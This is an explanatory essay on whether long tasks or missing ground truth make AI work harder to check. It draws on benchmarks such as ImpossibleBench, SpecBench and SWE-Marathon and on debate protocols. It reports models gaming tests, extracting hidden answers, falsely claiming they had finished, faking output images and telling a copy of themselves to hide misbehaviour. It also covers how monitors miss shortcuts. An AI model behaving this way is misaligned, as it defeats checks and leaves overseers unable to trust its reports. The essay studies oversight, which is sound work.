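Long tasks may also give an agent more opportunities for reward hacking. In June, METR (2026) reported that it could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because the model cheated so much. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. On one task, the model submitted code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested with the same agent software.

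The estimated 50% time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Its longest task takes a skilled human 30 hours, so the two higher figures come from extending the curve well beyond the tasks it tested. Leaving out the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

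This may be because length itself encourages cheating, or because long tasks are also harder and a model may cheat when it can't find an honest solution. METR adds that the instructions and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. To separate length from difficulty, researchers would need short tasks that no model can complete honestly.

### Cheating on short tasks

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created tasks like this by changing the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the instructions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of its tests requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. A model can pass by adding a special case for 7. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions when the tests conflicted with them, so any model that passes an altered task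 has cheated.

Some tasks asked for a single function and others for a fix to a large project. In the version where the researchers changed one expected answer, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of the single-function tasks and 76% of the project tasks. The models also had more tools in the project tasks, which gave them more ways to cheat, so task size may not explain the gap.

The instructions made an even bigger difference. In another version, where two tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the single-function tasks when the researchers gave it loose instructions, but on only 1% when they told it to stop and report any faulty test. A model's cheating rate on very short tasks can therefore range from almost none to almost all with no change in the tasks' length.

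Stricter instructions worked less well on the larger projects, where they reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%. Giving the model an explicit way to end the task and ask for a human reduced it further, to 9%. AI monitors detected 86–89% of the cheating in the single-function tasks but only 42–65% in the larger projects. So larger tasks seem to weaken some defences against cheating, although models also cheat on small ones.

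More recent models still cheat on impossible tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed 29% of the time that it had finished.

Models also take shortcuts on short tasks that they could complete honestly. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that was trained to fix bugs and rewarded whenever its code passed the tests. The tests examined only the final state of the code, so a fix copied from the project's website could pass as easily as one the model had worked out. The model used a suspicious shortcut in 51% of its attempts on SWE-bench Verified, where most jobs should take an engineer less than an hour, and in 31% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but if length were the main cause, we would expect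 the higher rate on SWE-bench Pro.

The Qwen researchers then added a monitor to the training. It examined the commands the model ran, the files the model opened and the websites it visited, and the reward was reduced when the monitor found a shortcut. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests using a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

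These figures depend on the monitor, because an attempt counts as cheating only if the monitor flags it. A model that had learned shortcuts the monitor didn't flag would also have scored well. The researchers regularly looked through new attempts for unfamiliar shortcuts and updated the monitor, which reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

They judge a check by three properties:

- *Scalability* means that the check is cheap enough to use on the huge number of attempts that training requires.
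- *Faithfulness* means that it measures what the user really wanted.
- *Robustness* means that it keeps working on unusual or deceptive outputs, and as a model gets better at exploiting it.

Most checks have only two of these. Automatic tests can check a lot of work and are fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what users want. AI judges can consider more of it, but models learn to exploit them. For example, when the researchers trained models to build web pages, the models began writing longer and longer code because AI judges that looked at the code and screenshots gave it higher scores. A judge that clicked through the working page didn't have this problem. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but can't review enough work. The researchers conclude that no fixed check will keep working as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

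A check can also fail when nobody cheats. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, requires a short final answer that a program can compare with a stored one. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. These problems can take a specialist hours or days, so they aren't short tasks in METR's sense. Comparing two answers is about as short as a check can be, but it is only as reliable as the problem and the stored answer.

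Stored answers can also go out of date. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that a check based on saved copies of web pages can approve an answer that was right when someone saved the page but is now wrong. Even a question that takes seconds to answer, such as who runs a company, has this problem.

### What happens as programs get larger

The most direct evidence for an effect of length comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents 30 programs to write, from a small data-file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together. For a database, one visible test might combine two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test might do both in one query. The written instructions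 required these combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever the size of the program, but often failed the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the hidden pass rate from the visible one and called the difference the reward hacking gap. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. The trend was loose, with an R² of 0.21, so length alone is a poor predictor of the gap in any particular run.

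Only part of the gap is cheating. In one clear case of cheating, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test programs and looked up their answers. But weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, and a weak model may simply fail to make the features work together. A supervisor who sees only the visible tests can't tell the two problems apart.

The larger programs also had far fewer visible tests for their size. Programs under 10,000 lines averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or about ten tests per thousand lines. Programs over 25,000 lines averaged 45,600 lines and 54 tests, or about 1.2 per thousand. The growing gap could therefore be an effect of length, of thinner testing, or of both. Zhao and colleagues combine the two, arguing that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests. To separate them, someone could match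 the smaller programs' rate by giving the largest programs about 470 visible tests each, including tests of features in combination, and see whether the gap still grows.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people put much more effort into the check. Its 20 tasks, which include building a C compiler and a copy of the messaging service Slack, would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Each of 13 combinations of model and agent software attempted every task five times, for 1,300 runs. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards cheating. In 132 runs (10.2%), it handed in work that clearly tried to bypass the check, and none of those runs passed.

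Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues had an AI agent search for ways to cheat, and they fixed any that it found. They also combined several kinds of test. In some tasks, the tests compare the new program with an existing one, while in others an AI agent operates the finished product as a user would. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), another benchmark of long coding jobs, treats the agent's code as a possible attack on the check. It rebuilds the program from its source code and runs it from an account that can't read the expected answers or change the score. If fewer tests run than should, the agent scores zero.

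The result that none of the 132 passed applies only to cheating that Desai and colleagues detected. They looked for traces of cheating in the record of each run, so a bypass that left no trace would count as an honest success, and they describe their rates as lower bounds for this reason. Even so, the study is good evidence that a check can withstand many obvious attempts to cheat during very long tasks. On the same 20 tasks, GPT-5.5 handed in a clear bypass in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

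A check like this still costs more when the task is longer. Each SWE-Marathon task needed a reference solution, several layers of tests and trial runs by AI agents, and testing all the models cost tens of thousands of dollars. Few companies would spend that much to check one ordinary job, but it might be worthwhile for a check they could reuse.

### Harm along the way

An outcome check covers the finished product, but an agent can do damage elsewhere. Suppose a company asks an agent to make a program run faster, and the agent deletes the company's backups to make room for its experiments. The new program is faster and passes every test, but the company might not notice the missing backups until it needs them. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test went beyond their test environments and acted on outside organisations' computer systems, which a score for the assigned task wouldn't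 reveal.

A short task can cause this problem too. An agent asked to free some disk space could delete the same backups with one command in its first minute. The supervisor could check afterwards that the backups still exist, but only if they thought to, and an agent could damage many other things.

A supervisor who wants to find unexpected side effects has to review what the agent did, and a long run contains more to review. Desai and colleagues report a median of 2,347 steps per run on SWE-Marathon, against 187 on SWE-bench. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless steps would produce about 2,300 false alarms per 1,000 runs on SWE-Marathon and about 190 on SWE-bench. Someone would have to investigate all of them or start ignoring alarms.

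Overseers can't safely rely on the agent's own account of its work. METR says that in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, but would worry if later models appeared much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

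Restricting what an agent can do makes some of this monitoring unnecessary. While the restriction holds, an agent with no internet connection can't reach an outside system, however long it runs. But a longer run gives it more time to find a gap in the restriction, and many useful jobs need some access. Desai and colleagues, for example, allowed internet access in 14 of their 20 tasks.

### What length adds

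In a simple model, the expected number of mistakes that a check can't catch is n × u × e, where n is the number of choices or actions in the task, u is the fraction of them that the check doesn't cover, and e is the probability that each one is wrong. A longer task has a larger n, and a better check has a smaller u. At a 1% error rate, a task with 200 choices and no coverage has two expected uncaught mistakes. A task with 2,000 choices also has two if the check covers 90% of them, but only 0.2 if it covers 99%.

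Wrong answer keys, contradictory tests and tests that an agent can edit are weaknesses of the check, and they can spoil a task of any length. Longer tasks involve more untested choices, more actions for someone to monitor, and more effort to test a program thoroughly. We can't attribute the growing gap in SpecBench to weak checks or to length until someone varies the two separately.

The formula is too optimistic if developers train a model against the check. Training removes the mistakes that the check catches and leaves the others, so the check misses a larger share of those that remain. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same when people do the checking, with errors in AI research concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them. This can happen with one-page answers as well as year-long projects.

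Some of the effect of length also comes from there being more work to supervise. Someone who supervises 40 short tasks with five untested choices each should expect as many mistakes as someone who supervises one long job with 200 such choices. But an early mistake can do more damage in the long job, because a wrong choice on the first day can spoil everything the agent builds on it, rather than the result of a single short task.

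## Which explains more, length or ground truth?

We can compare length and ground truth by holding one roughly constant and varying the other. The comparisons so far suggest that ground truth explains more. Some judgements that take minutes are easy to check and others are impossible to check, and the same is true of projects that take weeks. But people picked most of these examples because they were unusually easy or hard to check, so we can't use them to judge how well length predicts whether ordinary work can be checked.

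### When quick judgements deserve trust

A supervisor who has no test to run often has to rely on an expert's impression of the work. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, examined when such impressions are reliable. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuition worked well. They expected to disagree, but they settled on two conditions for skilled intuition:

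- The environment must be regular, so that the cues an expert can notice really do indicate what is happening or about to happen.
- The expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

The table applies the conditions to some of their examples.

| Judgement | Regular environment? | Chance to learn? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse senses that a newborn is developing an infection | Yes | Yes, from many sick infants |
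| A fire commander senses that a house is about to collapse | Yes | Yes, from many house fires |
| A fire commander judges a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding | Possibly | No, because such fires are too rare |
| A trader predicts that a stock will rise | No, because the price already reflects any useful public information | Plenty of feedback, but nothing to learn from it |
| An expert predicts political events many years ahead | No | Little, because the answers come late |

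Each of these judgements can be made in a few minutes, so their length can't explain why some deserve more trust than others. Kahneman and Klein also discuss a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and insurance analysts, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts.

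The same person can be reliable on some questions and unreliable on others. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable (money that customers owe) but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think most professionals have it. So a supervisor can't assume that someone who reviews an AI system's code well will also judge its research plans well.

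A task can be easy to check and still be hard to do well. Anyone can check tomorrow whether a stock went up today, but that doesn't help the trader predict it. It does give the trader's supervisor a record showing that the tips are no better than guesses. A supervisor of someone who chooses between research proposals may never get such a record.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for a track record. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate and could predict how they would do.

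A good record of predictions can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to confirm his suspicion but didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease. A supervisor who compared his predictions with what happened would have been impressed. The outcomes didn't depend on his opinion, but they did depend on his actions, which could also be true of an AI system that makes forecasts and acts on them.

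A believer in the horizon divide could cite the political experts, whose long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein argue that this is because history is too complex to predict that far ahead. The difficulty comes from the time between the forecast and the event, so an expert would still face it after spending a month on the forecast instead of a minute.

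### Long software tasks that AI can check for itself

The best-known comparison for long tasks measures what AI can do rather than what people can check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt looks at software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need new ideas. He estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times as long on these tasks as on METR's suite. He had expected a factor of about four, and he thinks well over 100 is plausible. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's suite was roughly 11 hours, so 20 times that would be about 220 hours, or five and a half working weeks. Greenblatt expects the horizon at 90% reliability to be much shorter.

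His explanation is that the AI can write a set of tests and then spend a huge amount of time improving its program until it passes them. The AI still makes mistakes and bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them and it can try again. Developers can also use the same sort of check to train the AI.

Greenblatt divides tasks into three tiers:

1. software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, so the AI can check its own work as it goes
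2. tasks that developers can readily check for training or evaluation, but that the AI can't easily check for itself
3. tasks that are harder to check.

He thinks performance drops most when the AI can no longer check its own work. The further drop seems smaller when the task is also hard for developers to check. This helps explain why the gap with METR's suite can be so large even though METR's tasks are also scored automatically, since an agent may not be able to use the scoring program while it works. Ground truth therefore helps an AI system most when the system can consult it before handing in the work.

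The factor of 20 is one researcher's estimate. Greenblatt based it on Carlini's C compiler, results from other groups and his own experiments. In those experiments, he gave AI agents two software projects that would take a person three to 30 years. He judges that the agents completed three to 12 months of useful work, but he doesn't name the projects, so outsiders can't test that judgement. The code was also low quality, and he had spent an hour or two writing guidance for the agents.

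The estimate also doesn't show that a supervisor could check the results. If the AI writes both the program and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both. An AI that thinks every fourth year is a leap year will write a test that counts 1900 as one, and its faulty program will pass. The supervisor needs an independent check, such as the original programs that Epoch AI used in MirrorCode.

### The same tasks are easy to split up

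A commenter on Greenblatt's essay offered a rival explanation, that these tasks may also be easy to divide into short ones. The commenter proposed measuring this by how long each person would need to work on a project if an unlimited number of people could take turns. When a program is being rebuilt and both its tests and the original are available, a newcomer can pick one failing test, see what the original does, fix the new version and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. If each newcomer can make progress in a few days, the project is closer to a long series of tasks of a few days each than to one year-long task.

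The commenter expected a team of such newcomers to make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover, and to write code that was hard to maintain. AI systems that rebuild programs seem to fail in much the same way. Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought it reasonably likely that AI's horizon on this alternative measure was only a few days. He added that such an AI could still have a large effect on real work because it could do so much of it.

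The two explanations are hard to separate because good tests also make a task easier to split. Without tests, a newcomer who changed one part of a program couldn't tell what the change had broken elsewhere. To separate the explanations, researchers could look at tasks that are easy to split or easy to check, but not both. Translating a thousand unrelated poems is easy to split but hard to check. Improving an algorithm that experts have already refined is easy to check, because anyone can measure its speed, but it may be hard to split if it depends on one good idea. Greenblatt tried a task a little like this, an AI research problem with easily verified results. The agents made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding and choosing ideas. This is only one task, but it suggests that being easy to check isn't enough by itself.

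*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) measures this aspect of length directly. It separates a task's *work*, the number of operations it needs, from its *depth*, the number of turns an agent has to take in sequence because each depends on what the last one revealed. Creating 500 unrelated files takes a lot of work but has little depth, because an agent can do it with one script.

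Huang and colleagues estimated the depth of tasks from six existing collections by telling agents how many turns they had and finding the smallest limit at which one succeeded. Of the automatically generated tasks that the agents could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns. Depth predicted how difficult a task was even after the researchers accounted for the amount of work. Every task came with an automatic check, so whether a task could be checked can't explain this result. At least one kind of length, depth, therefore affects AI's success at checkable tasks, though the study didn't measure whether it affects people's ability to check them.

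### How well people agree about long work

People have graded long work directly in two large benchmarks. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and video games, that had taken freelancers an average of 28.9 hours. Reviewers compared each AI system's version with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The reviewers agreed with each other 94.4% of the time.

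Agreement this high is very weak evidence of the reviewers' skill, because almost all the AI work failed, with final pass rates from 0.8% to 2.5%. Two reviewers who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time (0.025² + 0.975² ≈ 0.95). Individual reviewers may have passed slightly more than that, since the final rates come from majority votes and a further audit, but chance agreement would still be high. Better evidence comes from a recheck of 50 randomly chosen projects, in which two of the paper's authors found no AI work that the reviewers had wrongly failed.

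Agreement should become more informative as AI improves. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% of projects. At that rate, two reviewers passing projects at random would agree 73% of the time, so 94% agreement would be impressive. However, Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall because the remaining faults will be harder to see.

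In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare AI work with human work without telling them which was which. The tasks came from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. On the human-graded part of the benchmark, agreement between graders was 70.8%, with half credit when one called a tie and the other chose a winner. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. As with the freelance projects, graders agree more when the difference in quality is obvious.

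People hardly disagree when the question is narrow enough. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, graders judged work against one stated criterion at a time and agreed 99.8% of the time. About 70% of the verdicts were passes, so guessing can't explain this agreement. But Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed lists of criteria and found that work could meet them and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Graders can therefore agree on every small question even if the questions don't cover what the client wanted.

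| Study | What graders decided | Agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Would a client accept this? | 94.4% | About 95% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Which of two AI versions is better, or are they equal? | 56.9% | 33% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Is the AI's or the professional's work better, or are they equal? | 70.8% | At least 50% |
| *MKA* | Does the work meet this criterion? | 99.8% | About 58% |

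The 94.4% is not comparable with the 77% agreement on research proposals in TASTE, so the two figures do not show that people judge 29-hour projects better than one-page proposals. Guessing would produce 50% agreement in TASTE but 95% on the freelance projects, and the 77% applies only to pairs that passed a strict filter. Reviewers of freelance projects also had a finished product and a professional's version to compare it with, while the TASTE researchers had only a description of work that nobody had done.

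Review time is more useful for our question. On average, professionals took 404 minutes to complete a GDPval task and reviewers took 109 minutes to review it, or 27% as long. The freelance projects took more than four times as long to complete, but each review took 11.4 minutes, less than 1% of the working time. So task length is a poor guide to review time across these two benchmarks.

Much of the difference probably comes from the instructions and the quality of the work. Mazeika and colleagues asked reviewers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each project and to stop as soon as they found a critical flaw. Many flaws were obvious, since 35.7% of the AI submissions were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. A reviewer can reject a long project in a minute if the main file won't open, but approving one takes longer because the reviewer has to look for faults everywhere. 新智元's *AI打工大排行*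 (2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark, describes how GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model. Reviewers could detect the deception only by opening the model itself.

Patwardhan and colleagues also found that AI did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. 新智元 reports that this usual link between length and difficulty does not hold for the freelance projects. Both findings concern AI's success, not how easily people can check its work.

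### Why existing benchmarks can't settle the question

Suppose people can check 90% of ordinary work tasks that take a day but only 10% of those that take a year. A researcher building a benchmark needs to score every task, so they leave out the ones nobody can check. The benchmark then contains only checkable tasks at both lengths, as it would if the true figures were 50% for both, so it can't show how checkability varies with length.

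Most collections of long tasks, including METR's suite, have this selection problem. Greenblatt chose software that was easy to verify, and Huang and colleagues' tasks all have automatic checks. Mazeika and colleagues started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, and excluded 21 of them. One of their criteria ruled out work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation, which is meant to move a website higher in search results. This work might take a freelancer an afternoon or several months, but either way the client has to wait to see whether it worked.

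GDPval has a similar limitation because its tasks come with precise instructions and leave out work that depends on unwritten knowledge or conversations with colleagues. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe the tasks in both benchmarks as well defined and relatively self-contained.

The short counterexamples have the opposite bias, because people who write about forecasts and research proposals often choose them for being hard to grade. Most short tasks at work may be as easy to check as a sum or a calendar entry. If so, length could still be a decent rule of thumb.

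Some researchers have chosen tasks from real work instead of choosing ones that are easy to check. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. This reduces the selection problem, though it covers only one organisation. The scores also come from a list of criteria, so a high score for a research plan doesn't prove the plan was good.

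Benchmark builders could provide more evidence with little effort by publishing the tasks they reject, along with each task's length and the reason for rejecting it. If they reject long tasks much more often than short ones because nobody can grade them, that would support the average version of the horizon divide.

### A study that could compare them

A proper test would measure how often reviewers catch errors in ordinary work of different lengths, with and without access to ground truth.

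1. Researchers draw tasks at random from the records of several employers, with equal numbers lasting about an hour, a day, a week and a month. They keep tasks that nobody knows how to grade.
2. For each task, they record how long a skilled person needs, how clear the specification is, what ground truth exists and how long it takes to arrive. They do this before any reviewing starts, so that the results can't influence how they classify the tasks.
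3. Specialists plant one serious error in half of the finished outputs, and other specialists confirm that it is an error. The remaining outputs have no planted error, which lets the researchers count false alarms.
4. Where a test, answer key or reference exists, they choose at random which reviewers can use it. Some reviewers get a cut-down version of a long output with the same error in it, so that length varies while the error stays the same.
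5. They give some reviewers a fixed amount of time and others an amount that grows with the task, then measure how many of the planted errors each group catches.

The random choice in step 4 is the most important part because it allows a comparison of the same work with and without ground truth. Existing benchmarks compare different tasks that happen to have better or worse checks.

The invented figures below show the percentage of planted errors that reviewers might catch under each explanation.

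| Can reviewers use the ground truth? | Task length | If ground truth matters more | If length matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 hour | 80% | 80% |
| Yes | 160 hours | 65% | 9% |
| No | 1 hour | 40% | 73% |
| No | 160 hours | 24% | 6% |

In the column that favours ground truth, removing the check does more harm than making the task 160 times longer. In the column that favours length, reviewers miss nearly everything in month-long work even when they have the check. The real result could be a mixture, in which reviewers with a good test catch most errors at any length, but reviewers without one catch fewer as the work gets longer. Length would then matter only when ground truth is missing, as we would expect if long work is hard to check mainly because it takes so long to read.

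The method can't test judgements that have no known right answer, which is where the horizon divide's critics most need evidence. A specialist has to know the right answer to plant an error. They can put a false statement into a research proposal, but they can't turn a good choice of project into a bad one if nobody knows which project is better. The researchers could instead measure the share of tasks for which specialists couldn't agree on any planted error in the main judgement. A share as high for hour-long tasks as for month-long ones would count against even the average version of the horizon divide, while a steep rise with length would support that version.

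The reviewing time required is probably one reason that nobody has published such a study. To distinguish reliably between catching 80% and 65% of errors, researchers would need about 140 reviews in each group. If reviewing took 27% as long as the work, as in GDPval, each review of a 160-hour task would take about 43 hours. Two groups of 140 would take about 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work, before anyone reviewed the shorter tasks. Software would be easier to study because programs often come with tests that researchers can give to some reviewers and withhold from others, but studying only software would bring back the selection problem.

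## What follows for training and supervising AI systems?

Nobody has run a study that separates the effect of task length from the effect of missing ground truth. But developers have to train and supervise AI systems now, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

If length is the obstacle, developers can train a model on short tasks, where people can check its work, and test whether it behaves as well on longer ones. For example, they could reward it for honest reports about 500-line programs, then give it 50,000-line programs with planted bugs and see whether it reports the bugs. Supervisors could also split long jobs into parts that a person can judge.

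If missing ground truth is the obstacle, neither step helps with choosing between two research proposals, which is already a short task. Developers should instead train models on tasks where the truth is available and test whether good behaviour carries over to tasks where it isn't. Testing this is the hard part because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can directly measure how well a skill transfers to a task that nobody can evaluate.

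A developer's view of what limits human oversight affects what goes into training. A developer who blames task length would trust human ratings of one-page proposals and be wary of month-long programming jobs. One who blames a lack of ground truth would distrust those ratings and use the programming jobs if they had good tests.

### Splitting work and debating it

Suppose an AI system drafts a 300-page contract. One lawyer might need days to check it, but 100 lawyers could read three pages each in a morning. Splitting a job this way is called *decomposition*. It saves time but not labour, and a lawyer who reads pages 40 to 42 won't notice that they contradict page 200. Decomposition also works only if the parts need less expertise than the whole. In a 2025 essay on automating AI safety research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a giant team of average online workers could evaluate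 a new piece of string theory, even with the job split into many small tasks.

Debate is meant to spare people most of the reading. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a human then judges which gave the most true and useful information. If one agent makes a mistake, the other has a reason to point it out, so the judge can check that part and ignore the rest.

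For example, agent A adds up 1,024 invoices and reports a total. Agent B says the total is wrong. The judge has time to read one invoice.

1. A states the running total after invoice 512.
2. B says which half contains the error. If A's running total is wrong, the error is in the first half. If it is right, the error is in the second.
3. A states the running total halfway through the disputed half, and B chooses again.
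4. After ten rounds, one invoice is left. The judge reads it and checks whether it accounts for the difference between A's totals before and after it.

If A's total is wrong, B can always trace the error to a single invoice. If A has added correctly, A's figure for any invoice B picks will be right. A million invoices would take 20 rounds instead of 10, but the judge would still read only one invoice.

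*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a much more general result of this kind. In one version, A writes out every step of a computation, B names a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is. The honest agent needs little more computing power than the task does, even if its opponent has an unlimited amount.

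Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for a computation made of s simple logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. B's pointer to the disputed operation takes log₂(s) bits, and the other three are the operation's result and its two inputs. For a billion operations, the total is about 33 bits. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether the judge could read so little without that assumption.

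### Flaws that neither debater can find

These results depend on B being able to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes human debates about physics problems, judged by people who weren't physics experts. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument that had to contain an error, although neither side could say where.

They illustrate this with a number hundreds of digits long. The dishonest debater claims it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, so it must be prime. The opponent can run a quick test that proves the number is not prime, and so knows that one of the two claims is false. But identifying which one would require learning something about the factors, and finding the factors of such a number may be beyond any computer. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments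 of that form, but in the physics debates they saw no reliable way to distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones.

Length also affects whether people can trust an argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a flaw by searching, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) develop the idea of robustness without using a second debater, objecting that debate requires two equally able AI models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. Suppose a conclusion rests on thousands of small judgements and would stay the same if up to 5% of them were wrong. A dishonest AI would have to falsify more than 5% to change the conclusion, so 60 random spot-checks would catch it at least 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). The number of checks depends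 on how robust the conclusion is, not on how much work went into it. Spot-checks aren't enough if the conclusion depends on every judgement being right. The full protocol is more complicated, partly because the AI must not be able to change its answers once it learns which ones the supervisor will check.

### When the last step is a judgement

Debate works for the invoices because the judge can read the disputed one. Suppose instead that two agents debate which of two safety projects a group should fund. They agree about the costs, the methods and the likely results, and narrow their dispute to whether it matters more to detect lies in today's models or to understand why models lie. The debate has reduced a long argument to a question the judge can answer in a minute, but nobody has a ground truth to check the answer against.

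The 2023 proof doesn't remove this difficulty, because its standard of correctness is human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Debater A leaves out a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Debater B objects, so the question goes to human raters. If close to 75% of them see the flaw, A wins. This shows whether A predicted the raters correctly, but not whether the study is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say human judgement is fallible in many ways, and they leave as an open problem whether debate can work when the judge answers some questions wrongly.

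Estimating what percentage of raters would agree also takes many ratings, even though the number doesn't depend on the length of the work. The number depends on how far the final answer shifts when the raters' opinions shift. By the figures in the published protocol, even if the answer shifts no more than the opinions do, the judge needs about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though proofs like this often use far larger numbers than necessary.

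Bowkis and colleagues expect the same problem when people split up an overall safety assessment, the estimated probability that a new agent isn't scheming. Someone would still have to judge how much evidence each experiment provides about the new agent. Splitting the assessment is still worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is the case.

Their other objection applies even if people judge every part correctly. In the debates that theorists have studied, combining the parts is simple because the conclusion follows if each step is right. A safety assessment combines probabilities, and the right way to combine them depends on how the pieces of evidence are related. If ten reassuring papers rest on the same theory, a supervisor who checks each one separately can still badly underestimate the risk.

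The debaters could argue about how much the papers overlap, but someone would have to judge that too. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well agents combine evidence about related events with known outcomes. They also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that carry the same information. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict what the original research had concluded. Its predictions would be easy to score, and people would have less to read and fewer overlaps to consider. However, if the original research was wrong, new studies that led to a perfect score would have preserved its mistakes.

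### Scoring answers late, or against each other

When the outcome will eventually be known, developers can record a model's answer, score it later, and use the score to correct the model or decide how far to trust it. Besides slowing training, the wait may leave the model obsolete. A developer who releases a new model every six months and waits two years for a score will learn about a model four generations old. The score may still show whether the training method works, but it comes too late to correct the model that gave the answer.

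When the truth may never arrive, *peer prediction* offers a way to score people's answers by comparing them with other people's. The best-known method comes from Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

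People also earn points for accurate predictions, so they have a reason to take the second task seriously.

Suppose we ask a group whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people get this wrong. With invented figures, the scores might be:

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 75% | −0.14 |
| No | 35% | 25% | +0.34 |

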